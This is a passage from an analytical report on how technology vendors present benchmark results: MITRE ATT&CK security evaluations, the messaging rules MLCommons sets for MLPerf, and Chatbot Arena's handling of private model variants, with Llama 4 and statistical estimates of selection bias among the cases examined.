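Allie Mellen, the Forrester analyst who warned buyers about these claims after the 2024 round, has a more basic objection, which is that many steps in an attack are harmless in themselves. Opening a Unix shell, a window for typing commands, is one of the techniques in ATT&CK, but system administrators do it all the time. A product that raises an alert every time gets credit for a detection in the test, even though those alerts would waste a security team's time in everyday use. In earlier rounds, some products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario.

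Mellen writes that a vendor claiming 100 percent has probably shown only the favourable parts of its results, used settings unrealistic for a customer, or treated a learning exercise as a contest. Partial results do not explain Palo Alto's claim, which covered every step. Unrealistic settings are harder to rule out, because a well-designed product and an oversensitive one can produce the same number of detections.

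The vendors have a reasonable case too, since they submit to a public test whose results competitors can check, and buyers want to compare products. The chief executive of Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, calls the evaluations one of the few chances "to separate reality from marketing". Sophos tells its resellers that there is no single way to interpret the results. This is true, and it leaves every vendor free to choose its own interpretation. MITRE has also encouraged the advertising. One of its vice presidents, quoted by Trifiletti, compares the evaluations to the certifications that builders earn for meeting safety standards, although MITRE sets no pass mark.

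### What MITRE changed in 2024

In 2024, MITRE made vendors' loosest claims harder to support. It dropped telemetry as a category of detection, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. It also added harmless background activity to the tests, recorded false positives, and published the number and severity of each product's alerts. In remarks to CyberScoop that MITRE republished, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

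Forrester thought the new measures made the detection results especially useful. Techzine was less impressed, reporting that some vendors responded to the noise by turning it into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. Both can be right, because MITRE could not stop vendors from tuning their products for the test but published alert counts that revealed it.

But vendors did not have to mention those counts. In the 2025 round, CrowdStrike and Sophos both reported 100 percent detection. Forrester's analysis shows that CrowdStrike's product generated only a handful of detections per scenario and Sophos's hundreds, though many were of low or medium severity and customers might not see all of them. Sophos was also one of three vendors, with Cybereason and Cynet, whose products blocked activity in a test where all of it was harmless. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025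 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) notes that vendors avoided declaring outright victory this time, but several still advertised 100 percent in particular categories.

The products had also become harder to compare. Most vendors used to enter only their endpoint detection and response (EDR) tool. In 2025, Trend Micro entered a combination of endpoint, network and cloud security modules, and Cyberani entered a managed service. A customer who bought only Trend Micro's endpoint module would not get the combination that MITRE tested.

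### The 2025 withdrawals

Techzine counted 30 participating vendors in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. According to MITRE's lists, 11 of the 19 vendors from 2024 did not return in 2025, and three others joined, including CrowdStrike, which had skipped 2024.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced their withdrawals publicly, and all said they wanted to focus on other work. Microsoft said in June 2025 that it wanted to focus on product innovation and its Secure Future Initiative, an internal security programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). In December 2024 it had used its MITRE results to promote Defender. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted its engineers to work on "customer-focused initiatives". Palo Alto said it was redirecting engineering and testing resources, and in the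 same statement repeated its 100 percent claim and listed awards from SE Labs and AV-Comparatives.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted that the test takes a lot of vendors' time. He also told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE tries to make the test harder each year and may have gone too far in 2025. An annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed. A product manager at ManageEngine, a vendor that planned to enter in 2026, pointed to the alert counts and cloud systems, which were both new to the test.

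Others thought publicity had become the main purpose of the evaluations. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called them "vendor theater" on which companies spent heavily "for PR wins, not real security improvements". CrowdStrike competed with all three vendors, but it was taking part that year, so the criticism applied to it too. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, made a similar complaint.

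The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Taking part required substantial resources, but vendors had accepted that in earlier years, so the benefit must have changed. An obvious possible explanation for Palo Alto is that, after reporting 100 percent two years running, it could at best repeat the result, and it could keep quoting the old one without entering again. Fear of a poor result is an unlikely explanation for Palo Alto, but it could explain some of the quieter departures, since Techzine reports that about two-thirds of the 2024 participants detected less than half of the attack.

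The withdrawals also made the remaining results less informative. Average detection was 75 percent in 2022, 73 percent in 2023 and close to 100 percent in 2025. Techzine concludes that the test has become too easy to take seriously, while Clancy worried that it was too hard. They could both be right if preparing for the test is expensive and only vendors confident of doing well take part. The vendors' products may also have improved, and MITRE had changed what it measured, so the averages cannot show how much of the rise came from weaker vendors leaving.

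The vendors lost little by leaving. MITRE publishes the names of participants, and readers have to notice for themselves who is missing. Competitors sometimes point out absences. Palo Alto's guide to the 2024 results includes a chart that marks some rivals as "Opted Out", and Palo Alto itself opted out a year later. In its dispute with AMTSO, NSS Labs had argued that vendors who avoid a test together escape the blame that one would attract alone. Palo Alto and SentinelOne announced their withdrawals on the same day. There is no evidence that they coordinated, but neither had to explain to customers why it alone had withdrawn.

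VectorCertain, a small vendor, advertised itself as the company that did not walk away. In early 2026 it ran MITRE's published 2025 attack sequences on its own product and announced that it had blocked 100 percent of attacks. MITRE did not review the test, so the result is unverified. Publishing the attacks lets outsiders repeat the test, but also lets any vendor grade itself and cite MITRE in its press release.

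### MITRE's 2026 round and a rival test

MITRE promised to revive the vendor forum for 2026, and in February it set up an advisory council for ATT&CK as a whole. It also now seems willing to give scores, which it had previously refused to do. An invitation in the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) describes an Enterprise 2026 evaluation with "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". A common score would leave vendors less room to invent their own. The invitation does not define "vendor-controlled", which could refer to the day for configuration changes.

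It is unclear whether that round went ahead, or whether any of the three vendors returned. Field Effect announced in May that it would take part in MITRE's 2026 evaluations, but did not name the round. It also said it had participated in 2024, when it was not on the Enterprise list, so it may have meant a MITRE test other than Enterprise in both cases.

Palo Alto left MITRE's test but continued to enter others. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that it joined PIVOT, a six-month programme from SE Labs, alongside Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos. This suggests that in 2025 it objected to something specific to MITRE's test, perhaps the amount of work involved. Like MITRE's test, PIVOT follows an attack from start to finish, but according to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, vendors do not learn which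 hacking groups it imitates until testing is over, which makes it harder to tune a product for the test. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, expected in January 2027. SE Labs has not named Microsoft or SentinelOne among the participating vendors.

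## MLPerf and its rules for talking about results, 2018 to 2026

MITRE publishes its data and leaves vendors to calculate their own scores. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware, sets rules for what a company may say when it quotes a result, and even requires the footnotes to be legible. Speed is easier to measure than safety, so MLPerf shows how much such rules can achieve when hardly anyone disputes the measurements.

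### Intel and Nvidia trade figures in 2019

In May 2019 Intel announced that two of its most powerful processors, working together, had set a speed record by classifying 7,878 images per second with ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition model. The best figure on Nvidia's website was 7,844, for a single V100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs much of the world's AI. In its announcement, reprinted in insideHPC's *Intel Xeon Scalable Processors Set Deep Learning Performance Record on ResNet-50* (2019), Intel said the result "pops the notion of GPU's brute strength for AI".

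Both figures were the vendors' own measurements, not MLPerf submissions. The Register's *Bring it on, Chipzilla! Nvidia swipes back at Intel* lists several ways the comparison was unequal. Intel had compared two of its processors with one of Nvidia's. Intel's chips used 8-bit numbers, which require less computation per image than the more precise 16-bit and 32-bit numbers Nvidia's used. Intel's processor was still hard to buy, whereas the V100 had been on sale since 2017. Estimates put the price of Intel's chip at up to $50,000, while Amazon was selling the V100 for $5,999.

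Nvidia's reply had some of the same faults. Nvidia announced that its T4 GPU ran BERT, a language model, 59 times faster than a server with two Intel processors. But it chose an 18-core Intel chip for the comparison instead of the 56-core chip in Intel's announcement. According to the notes under Nvidia's table, the Intel server calculated at full 32-bit precision while the GPU used a faster mix of precisions, so the difference in precision now favoured Nvidia. The same post cited MLPerf as proof of Nvidia's lead, although none of the speeds in its tables were MLPerf results.

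### How MLPerf works and who runs it

MLPerf began in 2018 and gives vendors a common set of tasks. Its training benchmark times how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. Its inference benchmark measures how quickly a system runs trained models, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). The inference tasks come in several scenarios, including "offline", where all the work is available at once, "server", where requests arrive as they would from users, and "interactive", which demands faster responses.

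Vendors can enter two divisions. In the closed division everyone uses the same reference model, so differences in the results come from the hardware and supporting software. The open division lets vendors change the model to suit their chips. Each entry also has a category, so buyers know whether the system is on sale, in preview or still a research project.

Vendors run the tests on their own systems, and MLCommons publishes the results as official after peer review. MLPerf is not strictly an independent test, because the vendor operates the machine. Vendors also run the consortium. Russell (2021), in *Latest MLPerf Results*, lists a founding board of representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, plus one Harvard professor. By June 2026 MLCommons had over 125 members and affiliates, according to its announcement of that month's training results (MLCommons, 2026). AMTSO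 faced complaints that vendors outnumbered testers in the group that wrote its standard. Similarly, the companies compared in MLPerf help write the test itself, although they are also well placed to spot each other's tricks.

### What a vendor may say about a result

MLCommons enforces its rules through its trademark. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow other companies to use the MLPerf name only to describe their results accurately and in the required form, so the guidelines also cover companies that have never submitted a result. By contrast, AMTSO's main disclosure duties apply only to vendors that volunteer for them.

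The main text, table or chart of any claim about an MLPerf result must name the company that submitted the result, the benchmark and its version, and the system tested. A footnote adds the division, the scenario, the date and source of the result, and an identification number that readers can use to look up the result in MLCommons' database. The footnote must be clearly legible, and if an image appears alongside text, the vendor cannot put the footnote inside the image.

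A company that runs MLPerf without submitting the result for review must put "unverified" next to every score and add a footnote saying that MLCommons has not verified it. Under a rule like this, VectorCertain would have had to print "unverified" beside the 100 percent it gave itself on MITRE's published attacks. Only members and approved test partners can submit results for review, so a small company outside MLCommons cannot remove the label even if its result is correct. For MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, the *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit unofficial results altogether.

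Vendors may compare MLPerf results only with other MLPerf results from the same benchmark and scenario, and from versions MLCommons considers compatible. They must point out any difference in version, division, category, verification or number of chips. If they compare an open result with a closed one, they must also explain why the open result would not have qualified for the closed division.

These rules would have covered most of the problems with Intel's 2019 comparison. Intel could not have compared an MLPerf result with a number from Nvidia's website, and it would have had to disclose that it was comparing two chips with one and that its processor was not yet generally available. But the rules don't require vendors to point out differences in numerical precision, or in price unless the comparison is based on price.

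Vendors may calculate their own measures, such as speed per dollar or an average across several tests, but they must explain the calculation and may not present the result as an official MLPerf score. The rules on electricity use are stricter. A company that submits results may publish speed per watt only if it measured the power of the whole system with MLPerf's method. It cannot substitute the chip's rated power, as Nvidia did in 2019.

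An example in the guidelines shows how using a chip's rated power instead of the complete system's measured power can exaggerate an efficiency advantage. One system processes 1,000 frames per second with a chip rated at 250 watts, and another processes 900 with a chip rated at 150 watts. Dividing speed by rated power gives 4 frames per second per watt for the first system and 6 for the second, a 50 percent advantage. But the complete systems draw 500 and 400 watts, so the correct figures are 2 and 2.25, a 12.5 percent advantage.

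### Why timing matters

MLCommons does not let submitters publish their results before the official release date. Companies that have not submitted must wait another two weeks. Without that delay, a company could skip the review and still announce its own MLPerf score on release day, when journalists are paying attention.

Most press attention to MLPerf results comes quickly. When the June 2021 training results came out, Brittany (2021), who was tracking press coverage for MLCommons, counted nine original articles by the end of the day. One headline had Google and Nvidia tied, while another called Nvidia's chip the fastest available. Both headlines were defensible because Google had entered a system that was not yet on sale.

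MLCommons also gives journalists a general briefing with most of the participants. AIwire (2021) describes these briefings as friendly, but says individual vendors may hold more combative ones afterward. At one that December, Nvidia's Paresh Kharya said the company's system was five times faster than Google's, whose result came from an earlier round, and 30 times faster than a system from Graphcore, a chip start-up. Reporters who hear a comparison at a briefing don't get the footnote that would accompany it in writing. The guidelines cover public events, and MLCommons can direct a company to correct a claim publicly, but by then the articles have already been published.

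A company that breaks the rules must take the material down within three business days of receiving notice from MLCommons. Before MLCommons sends that notice, someone has to report the claim, and the executive director and the heads of the relevant working group have to confirm the violation. The guidelines set no deadline for those steps. Even a notice sent on the afternoon the claim is published would usually arrive after much of the coverage had appeared.

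The embargo also has a gap. On GitHub, where MLCommons keeps the guidelines, someone asked about an organisation that submits only a ResNet-50 result and then obtains an unverified result for another model, GPT-3. It could publish the GPT-3 result on the release date because it is a submitter, or it might have to wait two weeks like non-submitters because it submitted nothing for GPT-3. The guidelines define a submitter only as someone who has submitted results for review, which doesn't settle the question.

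### Graphcore's price comparison

Graphcore had stayed out of MLPerf until the June 2021 round, which it entered because customers kept asking how its chips compared with Nvidia's. Its 16-chip system, the IPU-POD16, was slower than Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX A100. In the closed division, Graphcore's system trained BERT in 34.49 minutes and ResNet-50 in 37.12, while Nvidia's took 21.69 and 28.77. In the open division, where Graphcore could adapt the model to its hardware, its BERT time was 27.75 minutes.

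Graphcore's *Raising the bar* called the results "outstanding" and advertised performance for the price instead. The IPU-POD16 had a list price of $149,995, and Graphcore put the DGX A100 at around $300,000. It claimed an advantage of 1.6 times on ResNet-50 and 1.3 times on BERT. The calculation multiplies the ratio of the speeds by the ratio of the prices. For BERT, Graphcore's system ran at 21.69 / 34.49, or 63 percent, of Nvidia's speed, and Nvidia's cost twice as much:

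0.63 × 2 ≈ 1.26

The arithmetic is right, so the claim depends on the price. ServeTheHome's *Graphcore Celebrates a Stunning Loss at MLPerf Training v1.0* (2021) pointed out that most customers do not buy the Nvidia-branded DGX. Other manufacturers put the same eight-GPU assembly into their own servers, and one from Supermicro was slightly faster than the DGX on ResNet-50. The article put the list price of such servers at $130,000 to $180,000. The table shows Graphcore's advantage at those prices, assuming the cheaper servers match the DGX's times. A figure below 1 means Nvidia's hardware gives more speed per dollar.

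| Price of the Nvidia-based server | ResNet-50 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| $299,999, the figure in Graphcore's charts | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| $180,000 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| $130,000 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Graphcore would break even on ResNet-50 if the Nvidia server cost about $194,000, and on BERT if it cost about $239,000. One reader of the ServeTheHome article objected that the claim might still hold if Graphcore also gave large discounts. But the lower prices were list prices, before any discount.

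Graphcore had a reasonable argument for comparing prices. Processors differ so much in design that a direct comparison can be hard to interpret, and customers have to work within a budget. Matt Fyles, Graphcore's head of software, said in ZDNet's *Graphcore brings new competition to Nvidia in latest MLPerf AI benchmarks* that the company could offer "more accelerators in the same price you pay for a DGXA100". Graphcore was also careful to base its price comparison on closed results, although its open result would have raised the BERT advantage to about 1.6.

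Nvidia accused Graphcore of cherry-picking. Kharya told ZDNet that a comparable Supermicro server cost only $125,000 and beat the Graphcore system on both tests. He also objected to comparing 16 chips with eight. That objection is weaker, since a buyer who gets the same work done for less money has no reason to care how many chips it took. Nvidia preferred to compare speed per chip, on which its A100 beat every other system then on sale. MLCommons does not take sides in such arguments. When Blocks and Files asked about a similar problem in a storage test, a spokesperson replied that the consortium "does not endorse a particular normalization scheme" (*Huawei shares views on MLPerf Storage benchmark*).

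#### Graphcore's announcement under the guidelines

Graphcore's announcement follows some of the late 2025 guidelines well and others badly. The 2021 rules may have been worded differently, so this comparison doesn't show that Graphcore broke them.

Graphcore stated both prices and gave enough detail for a reader to work out the number of chips on each side. But its footnote listed the identification numbers of its own results and not Nvidia's, and did not explain that the comparison was based on price. In the announcement, Graphcore also said that MLPerf "shows" its systems to be ahead on performance per dollar and called the results "third-party confirmation". MLCommons had confirmed the training times, but not the prices or the ratio that Graphcore calculated from them.

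The opening lines also mixed results from MLPerf's open and closed divisions without saying so. Graphcore reported that its larger system, with 64 chips, trained BERT in just over nine minutes and ResNet-50 in 14.5. The BERT time came from the open division and the ResNet-50 time from the closed one, where BERT had taken about 12 minutes. Further down, Graphcore added a chart for a model that MLPerf did not include and labelled it "MLPerf training: EfficientNet-B4 (non-MLPerf)".

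Full compliance with the guidelines would have fixed the footnote and the labels, but not the $300,000 figure. The guidelines require a vendor to disclose the basis of a price comparison and to make "clear and correct" statements about its results, but they don't specify which competing product to choose or where to look up its price. Disclosure still helped, because Graphcore's critics could check the figure. SemiAnalysis' *Graphcore Looks Like A Complete Failure In Machine Learning Training Performance* recalculated the comparison with a Supermicro server on 1 July, the day after the results came out, which is probably faster than MLCommons' takedown procedure would be. The Next Platform, however, repeated the claim that Graphcore's system cost half as much as Nvidia's, and credited it with "notable price/performance advantages".

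A vendor can follow the rules on calculated measures and still publish the comparison it prefers. In 2022 Nvidia again published a chart of speed per chip. In a note beneath the chart, Nvidia said that speed per chip was not a primary MLPerf metric, described how it was calculated, and gave the chip count and identification number for each company's result.

ServeTheHome instead concluded that Graphcore should never have submitted its results, and that other start-ups should take the outcome as a warning. This may be good advice for a single company, but if every company followed it, buyers would only see results from vendors that expected to win. Graphcore ignored the advice and entered the next round, where its 16-chip system overtook Nvidia's eight-GPU system on ResNet-50. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmark*, Nvidia considered that comparison inappropriate too, because of the number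 of chips.

### Penalties without a public case

Anyone, including a competitor, can report a violation of MLPerf's rules for talking about results. If the company and the officials handling the complaint cannot agree, the working group responsible for the benchmark can vote on the complaint. MLCommons can issue a public statement about the violation, ask the company to correct its marketing, or ban it from submitting results. If a company keeps breaking the rules, MLCommons can permanently mark its results as non-compliant in the database.

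MLCommons does not appear to have publicly cited any violations. The threat of penalties may be enough to make vendors comply, especially when their rivals know the rules and have reason to complain. MLCommons may also have settled many complaints privately, since the process starts with an email and the guidelines do not require it to publish the outcome. A buyer cannot tell which explanation is right, or find out whether a particular vendor has had to withdraw claims.

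The harshest penalties also hurt buyers, because if MLCommons bans a company, its future products won't appear in the official results. A ban is no threat to a company that never enters. The chief executive of Cerebras, another chip start-up, told ZDNet in 2019 that the company did not "spend one minute working on ...".

### The April 2026 inference round

The three largest US makers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, each claimed a top position in the results that MLCommons published on 1 April 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) explains why all three could. Nvidia connected 288 GPUs and processed about 2.49 million tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese language model. AMD passed one million tokens per second with up to 94 GPUs, but on two other models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. Intel promoted workstation chips, which did not compete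 with the other two companies' largest systems.

Dividing the totals by the number of GPUs gives about 8,600 tokens per second for each Nvidia chip and 10,600 for each AMD chip. But the companies ran different models, so those numbers do not show which chip is faster. The guidelines forbid vendors from making that comparison, but a reader who sees both announcements can still make it.

AMD did compare itself directly with Nvidia, using systems with eight GPUs each. These are the speeds it reported for its MI355X chip as a percentage of those of two Nvidia chips, the B200 and the newer B300:

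| Model and scenario | Against the B200 | Against the B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | about 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, server | 115% | 82% |

AMD's chip was clearly ahead of the B200 in three of the five tests, but ahead of the B300 in only one. An advertisement could truthfully say that AMD was 19 percent ahead of Nvidia or 18 percent behind, depending on the comparison it used. The Decoder calls these percentages the most transparent direct comparison available, and AMD deserves some credit for including the unfavourable ones. But AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, the model on which Nvidia reported its strongest results, so the table omits that model.

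The "unverified" rule seems to have worked in this round. AMD also quoted a result obtained after the deadline, 108 percent of the B200's speed, and noted that MLCommons had not verified it. Press coverage included this caveat. Much like the organisation in the GitHub question, AMD had official results for some tests and an unverified result for another, so it is unclear whether AMD should have waited two weeks to publish.

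Nvidia was the only company to submit results for all the new models and scenarios. By its own count, it has won 291 MLPerf tests since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined. Much of that lead is probably real, but a company that enters every test also has more chances to win. Nvidia is now leading work within MLCommons on a new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, which will measure how AI services perform under realistic traffic. The Decoder notes that this benchmark suits Nvidia's strengths. The messaging guidelines apply only once a test exists, so they don't limit a vendor's influence over what the test measures.

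They also don't cover companies that stay away. Google did not enter its latest chips in the April round, and Cerebras was absent again. When several large storage vendors skipped an MLPerf storage round in 2026, StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* warned readers not to conclude that their products were slow, since companies also skip rounds because of release schedules or a shortage of engineering time. Companies that enter can still benefit from a competitor's absence. In 2024 Intel advertised its Gaudi 2 chip as "the only benchmarked alternative" to Nvidia's H100 for generative AI, a claim that depended as much on who else had entered as on Gaudi 2 itself.

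A reader of the SemiAnalysis article suggested that MLCommons should publish a company's results only if it enters every category. This would stop companies from choosing only favourable tests, but it would have removed nearly everyone except Nvidia from the 2021 round, in which most submissions covered only one or two of the eight tests. A milder rule would require vendors to disclose how many of the available tests they entered. MLCommons already requires a footnote with every claim, but the footnote does not have to include that number.

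## Language-model leaderboards and private testing, 2023 to 2026

Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of language models, also did not publish how many versions of a model a vendor had tried there before one got a public score, though buyers needed that number. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tried 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

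Researchers at UC Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It became known as LMArena in 2024 and is now a company called Arena.

### How votes become a ranking

In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor to its site types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns which model wrote each answer.

A plain win rate would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. It gives each model i a strength π_i, so that

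P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

and Arena looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes. A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. Two models don't have to meet, because results against shared opponents connect them. Arena then converts the strengths into scores on a scale like the one chess players use. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of battles, and a 10-point lead about 51 percent.

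Visitors to Arena write new questions every day, so a vendor cannot simply train on the answers, as it can with a fixed exam. But the score measures which answers visitors like, and these visitors are not typical customers. Singh and colleagues mention a published sample of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and one of its models, Maverick, reached second place on Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Users were puzzled because the model they had downloaded seemed worse than some that ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was tuned for conversation.

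Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted. Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. It also said Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as Arena expected vendors to. Arena released more than 2,000 battles for the public to inspect and said it would add the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

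Meta had partly disclosed the difference by including "Experimental" in the entry's name and describing the model as "optimized for conversationality". It evidently thought Arena's policy allowed such an entry, so the two disagreed over disclosure much as Qihoo 360 and the antivirus labs had. A customer who saw only the ranking would still have expected the released model to perform better than it did.

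In an interview published in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats this as an admission of manipulation. LeCun does not name the benchmarks in the quoted remark, but it is consistent with what happened on Arena. If a vendor picks a different variant for each test, every score can be correct for the variant tested even though no single model achieved them all.

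### Counting the private variants

Singh and colleagues published their study in April 2025, the same month Meta released Llama 4. Several of them worked at Cohere, a vendor whose models compete on Arena, which they disclosed in the paper. Cohere had noticed in late 2024 that one of its models was appearing in fewer battles than rival models. When it asked Arena why, it learned that some vendors were privately testing several variants at once.

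The study draws on about two million battles and covers 243 models from 42 vendors. Arena removes private models from the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models which company had made them, and attributed a model to a vendor if its answers consistently named that vendor. They acknowledge that this method can produce errors.

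"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus 16 more from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. It reports none from academic labs. When Llama 4 came out, Meta published the score of only one variant, according to TechCrunch.

The sample ended just before the Llama 4 launch, so other vendors may have tested just as heavily before their own launches. Singh and colleagues point to one week in November 2024, when Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th, and Google again on the 21st with a different version. They think a vendor could hardly retake the lead so quickly without testing several variants in parallel.

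### Unequal access to votes

A vendor that tests more variants also sees more of the prompts visitors submit. Cohere received 5.9 percent of prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4 percent with three. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent.

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On the busiest day for each vendor, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34 percent of battles, compared with 3.3 percent for a model from the start-up Reka.

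Past questions help a vendor prepare for future ones because visitors repeat them. About 7 percent of the prompts from December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, taking 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o instead of people judging the answers. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the copy with the most Arena data scored 65.9 percent and the copy with none scored 66.5, so the Arena data had improved the model's answers to Arena-style questions without making it more knowledgeable.

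Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80 percent of proprietary models and nearly 90 percent of open ones. Bradley-Terry scores are reliable only if all models face similar conditions, but visitors' questions were changing. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. In the researchers' simulation of four models, withdrawing one while the mix of tasks was shifting changed the final ranking.

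### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Private testing can raise a vendor's score even if the vendor never uses the data. Suppose the vendor enters N variants with the same true score. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error that depends on which visitors voted. Assume the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error σ. Any single variant is as likely to score too low as too high, but the vendor publishes only the highest score, which is usually too high.

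Let Φ(x) be the chance that one error is below x standard errors. The chance that all N errors are below x is then Φ(x)^N. For x = 2, Φ(x) is 0.9772, so a single variant has only a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9772^27 ≈ 0.46, or 46 percent.

Averaging the highest error over all possible outcomes gives the expected excess:

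| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The standard error of an Arena score, σ, depends on the number of votes. For evenly matched models, ignoring ties, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes. Each percentage point equals about 7 Arena points, so σ is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 after 3,000. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high after 1,000 votes each, and about 13 points too high after 3,000.

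New votes can remove this excess, because luck with one group of voters does not carry over to the next. If Arena used only new votes, the expected excess would fall to zero. If it combined them with the old ones, the excess would shrink more slowly. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, for example, would leave 60 percent of it, or about 8 of the 13 points. New votes don't help if the vendor releases a different model from the one it tested, as Meta did. They also don't help people who read only the launch announcement, which appears before the new votes are counted.

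Variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the highest-scoring of 27 is expected to lead the average variant by 2√(τ² + σ²) points, and the real share of that lead is τ² / (τ² + σ²). For example, if τ is 10 points and σ is 6, the winner leads by about 23 points, of which 17 are real and 6 are due to luck.

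New votes would remove the 6 points but not the 17, because visitors do prefer that variant. The ranking can still be unfair to a rival that entered only one variant and so couldn't pick its best. It can also mislead a buyer who cares about something other than what Arena's visitors like.

### How large the effect was on Arena

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of private testing and got much larger gains. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation's results depended entirely on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the variants' scores.

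Arena ran its own simulation using real votes and found an excess of about 11 points with 50 variants of equal quality and 3,000 votes. The normal-error formula gives about 14, which is much closer to Arena's estimate of the effect of luck than to the researchers'. A gain of 50 points is possible only if the variants differ a lot in quality, and in that case most of the gain is real.

In one of two experiments on the live site, the researchers also entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. It was right that the gap didn't show a measurement fault, since two identical models with those margins would differ by about 12 points on average. But a vendor can exploit this noise by entering a model twice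 and publishing the higher score.

In the other experiment, they entered two different variants of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so visitors probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant. Cohere could have gained nine places just by testing both variants on visitors and releasing the one they preferred.

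### Arena's reply and the changes of 2025

Arena first responded that it publishes scores only for models that vendors release. Willison found this disappointing because a vendor could still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores secret. Ion Stoica, an Arena co-founder, told TechCrunch that the study contained "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis". Arena then published a reply to individual claims.

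Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said any vendor could test as many private variants as its system could handle, and large companies tested more because they built more. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four such models from Cohere on the main leaderboard, all entered for the researchers' own experiments. In the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that vendors could test multiple variants. This suggests that the earlier policy had not made this option clear, and vendors unaware of it could not use it.

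Arena also disputed the study's figures on open models. It put their share at 40.9 percent and said the study had put it at 8.8 percent. Most of the gap arises because the study counts fully open-source models (8.9 percent of the data) separately from models whose developers release only the weights (29.7 percent). Together, the two groups had 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

Arena pointed out that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge, so the doubled win rate does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The objection is fair, although ArenaHard's rankings have matched the live ones closely. Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy the site more that way. The motive is reasonable, but the practice still gives the leading vendors the most data.

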